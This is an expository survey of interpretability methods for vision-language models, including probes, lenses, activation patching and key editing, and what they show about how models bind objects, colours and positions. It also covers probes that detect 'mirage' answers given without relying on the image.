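Swapping latent tokens between two versions of a picture could show whether a model uses them to answer. Suppose one photograph shows a red motorcycle and an edited copy shows a blue one. Researchers would ask for the colour in both, save the latent tokens, and rerun the model on the red photograph with the tokens from the blue one. If the answer changes to "blue", the tokens carry the colour and the model uses it. If it stays "red", either the tokens don't carry the colour or the model relies on the picture instead. Researchers could separate these two cases by blocking the answer from attending to the motorcycle's visual tokens, so that the model could get the colour only through the latent tokens. As a control, they would also swap in tokens from a copy with a different background, to measure how often any swap changes the answer.

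The same test should cover AMVL, ReaLVR and the older models, since their results may well differ. Until then, the replacement experiments are the better guide to LVR, ILVR, LanteRn and Monet because they measured effects on the answer. We don't yet know whether AMVL's answers depend on its tokens.

### What a reader can infer

A person can check each statement a model writes about a picture against the picture. A false statement is a good reason to distrust the answer, but a true one does not show that the model relied on it. A mark or hint may have affected the answer even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. A crop shows which part of the image the software enlarged, but it doesn't show whether that part affected the answer.

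When the reason for an answer matters, changing the picture is more informative than asking for a longer explanation. If a model writes that a car has stopped because the traffic light is red, a user can turn the light green in a copy and ask again. If the explanation stays the same, the model probably did not get it from the light. If the explanation changes, the light did affect the response, though other parts of the picture may have contributed too. The same edit works on a model that uses latent tokens, but the user has no stated reason to test, so they have to guess which part of the picture to change.

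## What probes and lenses read from the activations

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations directly instead of relying on what it writes. A picture produces thousands of activations, but they have no labels. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from an activation, such as whether the corresponding part of the picture shows a dog. A lens describes an activation by the words or phrases whose vectors lie nearest to it, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

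### How a probe works

To build a dog probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled pictures, saves the activation h of each visual token after one layer, and fits

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the predicted probability that the token shows a dog, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned number, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the model. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures and compares its accuracy with that of a simple guess, such as always answering "no dog".

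Probes are small because a large enough network could find a dog without the model's help, using only the raw pixels, which contain everything the picture shows. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the activations can find the dog only if the model has already done most of the processing needed to recognize it.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) makes this precise for binding. It measures how much a representation Z reveals about O, a code for the objects in a scene, as

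I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at the activations, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers estimate H(O | Z) from a probe's average loss on new data. With enough data, this loss can't fall below the true value, so the probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and a better probe might find more.

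A successful probe shows that information is available in a model's activations, but not that it affects the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. The same applies to lenses. For example, a model could encode the color of every parked car in a street without using those colors when it writes "a busy street".

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards and asked for a set of items that met limits on cost and weight and several other conditions. Gemma 3 27B read every fact correctly from single cards, but with eight cards in the grid it chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time. Across the models they probed, the activations at the end of the prompt contained information about which items belonged to the correct set, yet the models often answered wrongly. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*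 (2026) reports a similar mismatch between activations and answers for questions about diagrams.

What a probe can read may still be related to what a model uses. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compared several versions of a model that reasons in latent tokens. In versions where a probe read the answer more accurately from the activation that produces it, damaging the latent tokens also tended to hurt performance more, with correlations as strong as 0.98 in absolute value. But the paper could establish this relationship only by damaging the tokens.

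Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report in *Where To Look?* that the visual tokens with the largest effect on an answer often lie outside the region the question is about. Finding "dog" in the tokens that cover the dog therefore doesn't show that the model gets the word from those tokens.

### Three lenses

A lens needs no labelled examples. Krojer and colleagues describe the common lenses as one procedure. It starts from a list of reference vectors, each with a word or phrase attached, and scores an activation h against every reference vector rⱼ:

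sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ)

The lens then returns the words with the highest scores, usually the top five. The lenses differ in their reference vectors and in the function f, which is either the dot product or the cosine. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it measures only how closely their directions match.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Function | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
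|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the vectors that score each word-piece at the model's output | dot product | 24% |
| Embedding lens | the vectors for word-pieces at the model's input | cosine | 32% |
| LatentLens | activations of words inside captions | cosine | 68% |

The percentages are averages over 15 models and all the layers tested. Nine of the models are the simple captioners that Krojer and colleagues built by joining frozen encoders to frozen language models, and the other six are ready-made models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

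For their own method, LatentLens, the researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions from Visual Genome, a public collection, through the language model as plain text. They saved the words' activations at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each word-piece. To read a visual token, the software finds the nearest saved activations, which may come from a different layer than the visual token. For a patch of a church tower, one of the nearest was the activation of "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks".

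The logit lens does poorly partly because it reads every activation as a prediction of the next word. In one test picture that contained printed words, it returned "es" and "potato" at the visual token where LatentLens returned "couch". Both are continuations of "couch", not descriptions of the patch. The logit lens works better in late layers, where activations are closer to the form that the output matrix takes as input. Tuned Lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, raised the share of readable tokens by 1.8 points for one pair of encoder and language model but lowered it for three others.

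The embedding lens has a different weakness. It compares visual tokens with words as the words enter the language model, before its layers have added any context. But visual tokens have already passed through a vision encoder, which mixes information from across the image. Krojer and colleagues found that even at the language model's input, visual tokens most resembled text activations from later layers, often layer 8 or 16. Visual tokens also changed less than text across layers. In the nine frozen models, their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

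### What counts as interpretable

The figure of 68% depends on a generous criterion. GPT-5 received the picture with a red box around the token and its eight neighbors, together with the top five words from the lens. The token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fitted. Of the words that fitted, 65% named something visible in the box, 19% were more loosely related to it (such as "peaceful" or "driving"), and 16% named something elsewhere in the picture.

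To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4% of cases. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5 disagreed with people in roughly one case in six. The κ between them was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%, so GPT-5 achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This is good enough to rank the three lenses, but it doesn't show whether one fitting word out of five is a sensible standard.

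Two of the researchers' control experiments help answer that. In the first, a connector had learned almost nothing after 100 training steps, and only 11.7% of its visual tokens passed, so lucky matches explain little of the 68%. In the second, they trained a connector to classify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. About 38% of its tokens passed, although the matching words were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A token can therefore pass without the lens revealing which object it shows.

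LatentLens also has an advantage because its candidate words all come from image captions, while the other two lenses choose from the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of computer code. Krojer and colleagues also joined fragments into complete words for LatentLens before passing them to GPT-5. Restricting the embedding lens to words from the same captions would show how much of the gap comes from the candidate list and how much from using words in context.

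Even a good match leaves most of an activation undescribed. In several models, the cosines between visual tokens and their nearest text activations at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4. The squared cosine is the share of an activation's squared length that lies along the matching direction, which is 16% for a cosine of 0.4 and 4% for 0.2. These similarities are meaningful, because unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions usually have cosines near zero. But the other 84% or more could hold the token's position, details of its texture, traces of neighboring objects or nothing useful, and we can't tell which from the nearest word.

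Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the matches, while color words fell from 5% to 6% in early layers to about 3% in late ones, and shape and texture words stayed below 1%. Krojer and colleagues note that Visual Genome may cause part of this bias toward nouns, since its descriptions mostly name things. The words also leave out an object's identity, which is a more serious omission for the question of separate object codes. If a picture contains two mugs, the lens can return "mug" for tokens on both, but the word doesn't show which mug a token belongs to or whether two tokens belong to the same one.

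Unreadable tokens may reflect a fault in the lens. In the original results, 33% to 35% of tokens were interpretable in the two largest LLaVA and Qwen models. In November 2026 the researchers traced these low scores, and a smaller dip in Qwen2-VL-7B, to a few text activations that were the nearest neighbor of most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. They removed the effect by rescaling visual and text activations separately so that every dimension had the same average and spread. Roughly 50% to 80% of tokens were then interpretable at every layer of the three models. The average of 68% predates this correction and is probably too low by the study's own criterion.

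A model can also be highly interpretable and still caption poorly. The models built on DINOv2 had about as many readable tokens as those built on CLIP or SigLIP, but wrote much worse captions. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the concepts found by LatentLens affect what a model writes. They tried blanking out 30% of either the readable or the unreadable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but omitted the results because some models behaved very strangely.

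### Whether two patches belong together

A probe can test for something that single words miss. The same-object probe that Li and colleagues built takes the vectors of two patches, x and y, and its most successful form is

p = σ(xᵀ W y + b)

where W is a learned matrix. The product xᵀ W y multiplies every number in x by every number in y, weights each result by an entry of W, and adds them all up. W is symmetric, so swapping the two patches changes nothing.

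A simpler linear probe, which adds a score for each patch (w · x + w · y + b), can't represent this relation. Suppose each dog patch contributes u and each sofa patch contributes v. Two dog patches then score 2u + b, two sofa patches 2v + b, and one of each u + v + b, which is halfway between. If the probe correctly gives both matching pairs positive scores, the mixed pair's score is also positive, and the probe wrongly joins the dog to the sofa. The matrix form avoids this problem. If dog patches are (1, 0) and sofa patches (0, 1), a W with 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, together with b = −2, gives matching pairs a probability of 0.88 and mixed pairs 0.12.

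Li and colleagues trained these probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the best layer of each encoder, and the last column shows how many of that rule's errors the probe avoids.

| Encoder | How it learned | Accuracy | Errors avoided |
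|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching different views of the same image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised ViT-L | naming the main object in an image | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | matching images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | filling in hidden parts of images | 76.3% | 14% |

Applying a single cut-off to the distance between the two patch embeddings reaches 77.2%, a stronger baseline than always answering "different". DINOv2-Large beats this baseline by 13 points and CLIP beats it by about 6, while MAE falls slightly short. CLIP, MAE and the supervised model have similar architectures and sizes, so the differences suggest that grouping patches by object comes from training and doesn't follow automatically from the architecture.

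CLIP's result matters most for captioning, because most captioners use contrastive encoders such as CLIP or SigLIP, and few use the encoder that scored 90.2%. The language models in most captioners therefore probably start from a weaker grouping signal. However, the test may have understated CLIP's ability. To match DINOv2's patch grid, the researchers cut each picture into several crops and encoded them separately, so patches in different crops could not exchange information. All these probes also read only the vision encoder, so they don't show whether the grouping survives in the language model.

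### A relation between patches or a label for each object

There are two ways a network could encode which patches belong together. It could give every patch of the dog a shared label, like the box numbers in older captioners, or it could encode only how strongly each pair of patches goes together. Li and colleagues compared these possibilities with a second kind of probe, which first assigns each patch to an object and then compares the assignments:

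p = softmax(V x + c), q = softmax(V y + c), score = Σₖ pₖ qₖ

Here pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the first and second patch belong to object k, and V and c are learned. If one patch has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two objects and the other has 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If each patch contained a clear label for its object, comparing labels should work about as well as comparing the patches directly. Comparing labels worked worse, which suggests that the encoder represents a relation between patches more than a label per object. This isn't conclusive, because the label probe had to assign every object to one of ten numbered places. The numbers are arbitrary, so "object 3" may be a dog in one picture and a lamp in the next. If the encoder gives each object a code that changes from picture to picture, the label probe might miss it, while the probe that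 compares patches directly could still pick it up.

Better evidence comes from how the signal changes with distance. A label shared by the whole object should link two of its patches equally well wherever they are. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability that the probe joins two patches of the same object depends on the distance d between them, and fitted the curve

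P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ, and c is the level that remains. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, with λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline, with λ about 7.6. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to classify distant parts of one object as different objects. On ADE20K, the probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of at least 64.

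Singal acknowledges that some decline is expected because nearby parts of a picture look alike. In DINOv3, the decline ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the type of probe. Still, it appeared with every type of probe and at every object size, which is hard to reconcile with a single clean label per object.

Singal also found that the probe separated two objects of the same kind 12 to 13 percentage points less reliably than two of different kinds. With a plain similarity measure, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. So part of what looks like grouping by object is grouping by category, which helps least when a picture contains several similar things.

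Li and colleagues observed this directly in DINOv2-Large. Their test picture contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped regions that looked alike, middle layers distinguished the individual objects, and later layers increasingly treated all the red cars as one. A separate probe for position became less accurate at layer 21, so the encoder may stop distinguishing the identical cars as it loses information about their positions.

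In another test, the researchers used four identical cars and subtracted one car's activations from those of the matching patches in each of the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, one per car. This looks more like a code for each object, because all the patches of a car share roughly the same offset. But the cars also stood in different places, and a shift in position would change every patch of a car in a similar way, so the test doesn't show that the offset is independent of position.

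Some evidence suggests that the encoder uses the grouping signal. Li and colleagues took the part of each activation that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of a picture, which lowered a score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2. When they instead replaced that part with its average over each true object, the score rose to 37.0. However, shuffling also disturbs anything else stored in the same directions, and neither test involved a caption. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

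### Axes for objects and positions

Lenses find only what words can express, and probes find only what researchers have labelled. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, instead used independent component analysis, a standard statistical method that searches a large set of vectors for directions without using labels. It gives each activation h a score on each axis,

s = a · (h − m)

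where m is the average activation and a is the direction of the axis, and it chooses the directions so that the scores on different axes are as statistically independent as possible. The researchers then looked at which parts of which pictures scored highest on each axis.

They applied the method to every layer of the language models in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, using 740 photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object. Some axes in Qwen3-VL responded to broccoli or zebras, others to the upper left or lower right of the picture, and a few to black regions of any object. The position axes would be hard to read with a logit lens, because being near the upper left doesn't correspond to any particular next word.

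Kitano and colleagues classified each axis by looking at the 100 visual tokens that scored highest on it. They called an axis object-selective if more than half of those tokens showed the same kind of object, and position-selective if the tokens' coordinates varied by less than the size of one token. Object-selective axes were common in the early layers of all three models and became rarer towards the middle. They then became more common again in Gemma and LLaVA but stayed rare in Qwen, where position-selective axes increased.

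The object counts may be too high, because the rule doesn't require an axis's top tokens to come from different pictures. The main analysis used 740 axes for 740 pictures, so an axis that responded to a single photograph of a large zebra could count as selective for zebras. Repeating the analysis on Qwen with 74 axes gave the same overall trend, which makes single-picture axes a less likely explanation for it. The position axes are less vulnerable to this problem, because no single picture has 100 tokens in such a small area.

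When selective axes decline, the model may still hold the information, spread across several directions. The axes also don't identify individual objects, because every zebra scores highly on the zebra axis and every object that passes through the upper left scores highly on the axis for that position. A model could tell two zebras apart by combining the two kinds of axis, but the combination would encode a zebra at a place rather than a particular zebra. Kitano and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that the models use any of these axes when writing.

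### Looking for mirages in activations

Probes might also help with oversight by warning when a model answers without relying on the picture. Such answers, called mirages, are easy to recognize when no image was supplied, but they could also occur when one is present. *Mirage Probes* tested whether activations reveal mirages in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on medical and university-level questions.

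Nobody can see directly whether an answer relied on the picture, so the researchers inferred a label from behavior. They ran each question with and without its image and compared the responses:

- If both gave the same answer in similar words, with a cosine above 0.7 between their word counts, the response with the image counted as mirage-like.
- If the response without the image said that the picture was missing or that the model couldn't answer without it, the response with the image counted as not mirage-like.
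- If the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer or description with it, the researchers left the case out.

A probe could learn to separate these groups by topic or wording alone. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question four times without changing its meaning. When some versions led to mirage-like responses and others didn't, they paired one of each for training, so both examples had the same image and nearly the same question. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses to test how well wording alone could separate the groups.

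The table shows accuracy for probes trained on these pairs and tested on balanced sets, where guessing scores 50%. The single-activation probe uses only the activation from the run with the image. The difference probe uses that activation minus the one from the run without the image. VQA-RAD is a set of radiology questions, and the last column combines it with two other benchmarks.

| Model | Method | VQA-RAD | All three benchmarks |
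|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | words of the response | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | single activation | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | difference | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | words of the response | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | single activation | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | difference | 96.0% | 77.4% |

The single-activation probes beat the word classifier by 7 to 13 points, so the activations seem to contain information beyond the wording. But a detector that is wrong 28% to 39% of the time on mixed questions would be of little use by itself. The paper also reports up to 81% for single-activation probes on parts of the attention layers, but that figure is for the best of many positions, chosen by test score, which inflates it.

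The difference probe looks far better. It needs a second run of the same question without the image, but not a pair of reworded questions with opposite labels. Trained on unpaired examples, it still reached 92.1% for Ovis and 84.4% for Qwen across all three benchmarks.

That second run also determines the label, because a response counts as not mirage-like if the model, run without the image, responds that it can't see one. If the averaged activations from the second run include that statement, as the described method suggests, the difference probe may largely be detecting whether the model reported the missing image. Anyone with both responses can check that by reading them. The single-activation accuracies are therefore the better measure of how much a model's internal state reveals about an answer given with the image.

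The label can also be wrong. Suppose a model guesses "pneumonia" without the X-ray, then correctly finds pneumonia when given the X-ray and describes it in similar words. This counts as mirage-like under the rule, although the X-ray may have determined the second answer. Another model might say it can't answer without the image but guess from the text once any image is attached, and that response would count as sound.

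*Mirage Probes* goes on to suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other it builds a false internal picture and answers from that. As evidence, the paper compares how much a question raises the model's probability of the correct answer a* over a prompt that only asks "What is the answer?":

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | empty prompt)

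For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on the university-level questions and 0.30 on one set of medical questions, but −0.41 on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD. The text of the radiology questions thus did not help the model reach the right answer, yet mirage-like responses were common there too. This is consistent with a false internal picture, but also with ordinary guessing that is often wrong. The paper presents the distinction as a hypothesis and says testing it would require changing the activations.

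The researchers found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder, but this was inevitable for the training pairs because both questions in a pair use the same image. The encoder receives only the image, so its activations are identical for both questions. Changing the image would give a better label. If researchers replaced an X-ray that shows pneumonia with one that doesn't and the model still answered "pneumonia", they would have direct evidence that the answer didn't depend on signs of pneumonia in the image, and they could train a probe on such cases.

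## Interventions that test whether objects have their own codes

To find out whether a model uses the information that probes and lenses read from an activation, researchers change the activation and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. The four tests of a discrete object representation are that identical objects have different codes, that researchers can locate an object's code, that the code doesn't depend on the object's features, and that changing the code changes the output accordingly. Only experiments that change activations can apply the last test.

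### Swapping an activation between two pictures

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. If h(x′) is the activation at a given layer and position for a second input x′, the patched output is

y = f(x; h ← h(x′))

The later layers continue with the copied activation in place of the original.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, used patching to find out what a model has worked out just before it names a colour. Suppose one picture shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the prompt asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The answer is red. A second picture has a black square on the right, and its prompt asks for the square to the right of the middle one, so the answer is black. Copying the activation at the end of the second prompt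 into the first run can have three results:

- The model still answers "red". The copied activation doesn't yet contain anything that decides the answer.
- The model answers "blue". The activation carried a position, the third in the row, and the model looked up the colour at that position in the first picture.
- The model answers "black". The activation carried the colour itself.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, patching layers 0 to 19 left the answer at "red", layers 20 to 22 gave "blue", and later layers gave "black". "Blue" is the most informative result because it isn't the correct answer to either question. The model therefore first identifies which position the question is about, then retrieves the colour at that position. These results are averages over 100 pairs of pictures, and the same sequence appeared in all five models tested, including Gemma 3 4B, though at different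 layers.

Changing the position code at the end of the prompt changes the output. The code also works across pictures with different colours, so it doesn't depend on colour. But "third in the row" could refer to an object or a place, and this experiment can't show which.

### Removing an object's tokens

The code at the end of the prompt must draw on the visual tokens, and removing some of them shows which ones matter. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Neo, Ong and colleagues replaced selected visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. They chose simple photographs with a small object, the only one of its kind in the picture, that covered about 2% to 4% of the image. They kept only the photographs where the model named the object but failed to name it when they covered it with noise, which excluded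 objects that the model could guess from the scene.

The table shows how many correct identifications became wrong. The gradient method picks the tokens that most affect the model's "yes" answer when it is asked whether the object is there.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the picture | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
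| The object's own and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Chosen by gradient | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Chosen at random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The object disappeared from more than 70% of the descriptions only when the researchers also replaced the adjacent tokens. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so some of the information about a cup is in the tokens for the table around it. The information is still fairly local, since replacing 40 of the 576 tokens at random made almost no difference.

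The exact percentages are uncertain. For descriptions and yes-or-no questions, every figure in the first three rows is a multiple of 1/39, so these results probably come from about 40 pictures, although 4,318 passed the filter. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern: 82.9% of its descriptions no longer mentioned the object when the object's own tokens and the adjacent ones were removed.

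Neo and colleagues located information about an object but didn't isolate a code for it, because replacing a cup's tokens removes its colour, shape, category and position all at once. A picture with only one cup also can't show whether the model has different codes for two identical cups.

### How Qwen2-VL-7B finds an object and fetches its colour

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, separated an object's position from its features. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of coloured shapes and an unfinished caption, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". To complete it correctly, the model has to identify the object missing from the caption and then describe it.

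The researchers patched each of a layer's parallel attention operations, called heads, separately at the end of the caption. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, so the next word should be "blue". They used two kinds of second picture:

- To find heads that carry position, they put the same shapes on opposite sides. The missing blue circle is now on the left. A head that carries its position brings "left" into the original run, where the object on the left is red, so the answer should change to "red". A head that carries colour still brings "blue".
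- To find heads that carry features, they kept the positions but changed the missing object, for example to a green star. A head that carries colour should change the answer to "green", while a head that carries position should change nothing.

They measured the effect of each patch as

s = [M*(new) − M*(old)] − [M(new) − M(old)]

where M is the model's score for a word before the patch and M* is its score afterwards. If "red" scores 3 points below "blue" before the patch and 2 points above it afterwards, s is 5. Heads that carried position were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and heads that carried features were in layers 21 to 27. This agrees well with the switch from position to colour that Cui and colleagues found in the same model.

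The researchers then edited the position codes directly. In attention, a query at one position selects other positions by their keys. If the query contains a code for "upper left", changing which tokens have that code in their keys should redirect the model to another object. For objects at positions A and B, the edit was

D = average of (key at B − key at A)

new key at A = key at A + D

new key at B = key at B − D

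Each picture had four objects in a 2-by-2 grid, and the model had to name the colour of one of the shapes. When the edit was applied to layers 21 and up, the model gave the colour of the object at the other position 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The edit was far less effective in earlier layers, or in all layers at once.

This is good evidence for three of the four tests. The researchers located the code, and editing it makes the model report another object's colour. Because D is an average over many pictures with different shapes and colours, it can't contain the features of any particular object. But every object had a unique combination of colour and shape, so the experiment never tested identical objects. Two identical squares would presumably have different codes, but only because they are in different places.

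The codes also affect the order in which the model lists objects. When Assouel and colleagues asked the model to list four objects in a grid, it always went from left to right and top to bottom. When they gave another object the first object's code, the model always started its list with that object. When the objects were arranged randomly, the model only tended to follow the reading order.

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, extended the work to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. Both versions describe an earlier stage in which some heads look up the positions of objects the caption has already mentioned. In the later version, the researchers also moved a 2-by-2 group of objects around a 3-by-3 grid so that one object always stayed in the central cell. In the Qwen models, the code for that object depended mainly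 on its place within the group rather than in the picture. A code for "lower right of these four" is more like an entry in a list than a pair of coordinates. This pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

### How blurred codes lead to binding errors

If models use position codes to bind features, weaker codes should cause more binding errors. In tests by Assouel and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B completed 99% of captions correctly for pictures of nine objects that each had their own colour and shape, and 89% when the objects shared colours and shapes. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects were more distinct and 59% when they shared colours and shapes. The model's activations also reflected the objects' true positions less accurately when objects shared features.

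Interference in attention could explain the blurring, since Haputhanthri and colleagues found that wrong letters attract more attention when they share a feature with the target. Suppose a caption mentions a red square, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on that square, 0.2 on a red circle and 0.2 on a blue square. The position code it retrieves is then

0.6 × square's position + 0.2 × circle's position + 0.2 × other square's position

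This mixed code partly marks all three objects as already mentioned. When the model later looks for an object the caption hasn't mentioned, it may therefore skip the red circle or fetch features from the wrong place.

Assouel and colleagues tried to repair the codes by patching. In the pictures with shared features, they replaced the layer 18 activation at the end of the caption with an average from easier pictures in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with 16, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. In the later version, a similar repair recovered between 11% and 50% of the loss in four models.

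These repairs show that a better position code improves binding, but not necessarily that a blurred code caused the errors. The replacement supplies the missing object's position, so it would also help a model that had a sharp code for the wrong object.

*Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, an independent blog post, confirmed the general sequence from position to features but found smaller gains from the repair. With nine objects, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.9 to +7.7 points. The Qwen models were already at least 92% accurate on the pictures with shared features, so they had little room to improve. The reproduction was done on a small budget and used only one example per condition to identify the heads, which probably explains some of the differences.

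### Two sources of position information

Position codes could come from the vision encoder or from the language model. Cui and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder's output to tell whether a token came from the left, middle or right object in a row. The probe's accuracy was nearly perfect. When they applied it to background tokens, it gave the tokens above and below each object that object's label, so its predictions formed vertical strips.

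They then tested whether the model used this information. For example, if the original picture had a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, a second picture had them the other way round. The researchers copied the red square's tokens from the right of the second picture to the left of the original, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the second picture to the right of the original. The colours stayed where they were, but the tokens now carried position information from the opposite side. Swapping only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping their strips as well did, even at the encoder's output, before the language model had processed anything.

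The two swaps differ in size, however. Qwen2-VL-7B uses 144 visual tokens for each of these pictures, and the larger swap replaces two thirds of them. The two squares take up 8 tokens and the two strips 96. Swapping the strips but not the squares would show whether the background information is enough by itself.

The strips may also have little to do with the objects. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned code for each patch's coordinates at the start, and the strips are present before the first attention layer. At that stage a background token can't contain information about a nearby square, so the probe must be detecting the column. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which supplies position only inside the attention operation, the strips form over the first five to ten layers of the encoder. Cui and colleagues suggest that the strips may be a by-product of how encoders handle position.

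To test how well the language model could find positions on its own, the researchers removed the position information from the encoder's output. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre, and took the background tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma 3 4B. Guessing would give 33%. The models could still find some positions, presumably because the language model receives the visual tokens in a fixed order.

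Under these conditions, swapping only the squares' own tokens did change the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The language model had therefore built its own position codes and attached them to the objects. These codes contained almost nothing but the order of the objects, whereas the encoder's position information also contained their place in the picture.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the order comes mainly from the encoder, with the language model as a backup. Mistral's Pixtral-12B is an exception. Its language model seems to build the order with little help from the encoder, and Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

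### An index for each object or a map of the picture

An index is a separate pointer to each object, like a number in a list. A map holds information about the whole layout, including places with no object. The evidence supports both, at different points in the network.

The encoder's output looks more like a map, because position information covers the background as well as the objects, and changing an object's own tokens isn't enough to change where the model places it. The activation at the end of the prompt looks more like an index, since it identifies one object by its place in an order and works the same way regardless of colour. The backup codes that the language model builds are the best candidates for indices on the objects themselves. The simplest explanation is that these models keep a map of the picture and compute a pointer to an object when a question or caption requires one.

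Researchers still disagree about whether the position codes are local to each object. Assouel and colleagues report that they are, because editing the keys of only the object's own tokens redirected the model to another object. Cui and colleagues found that swapping those tokens was not enough. Assouel and colleagues doubled the average difference between positions and edited several layers, which may redirect attention even when the natural signal on the object is weak. But the 2025 experiment worked without doubling, so the strength of the edit can't fully explain the disagreement. The questions also differed, since one group asked for the colour of a named shape and the other for the square beside another square. *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* could not reproduce the later key-editing result, even after using 36 examples to identify the heads in one LLaVA model. So far,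 the claim that the codes are local to the objects has less support than the claim that the model uses position to retrieve features.

Neither the index nor the map has clearly passed the test of identical objects, because all these codes depend on place. A video of two identical mugs changing places could test this better. Researchers could patch the code that picks out the left mug at the start into a question about the end of the video. The code follows the object if the model then describes what has happened to the same mug, now on the right, and refers to a place if the model describes the mug now on the left.

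### From grids of shapes to photographs

With grids of coloured shapes, researchers can change one factor and keep everything else the same, which photographs rarely allow. But the grids have an obvious order, no overlapping objects and few distractions, so a model may use position codes for them and rely on other information for a photograph of a crowded kitchen.

Assouel and colleagues used more realistic images, 200 computer-made scenes of two coloured animals on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. Editing the position codes made every model name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, for every type of head. They chose the edit strength and number of heads that worked best for each model and head type, so these figures are close to a best case. Each scene also still had a clear left animal and a clear right one.

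Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, tested whether codes from artificial pictures work on real ones. They placed objects at 16 positions on natural backgrounds and saved the activation of the object's word in a question, such as "dog" in "Is there a dog?". For each position they computed

code = average over objects of (activation at this position − that object's average over all positions)

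The subtraction removes what is specific to the object and leaves what depends on its place. The researchers then added these codes to object words in questions about ordinary COCO photographs. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of about 64% of left-or-right judgments, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same length. The codes therefore transfer to photographs, although nearly half of the effect could come from simply disturbing the activations.

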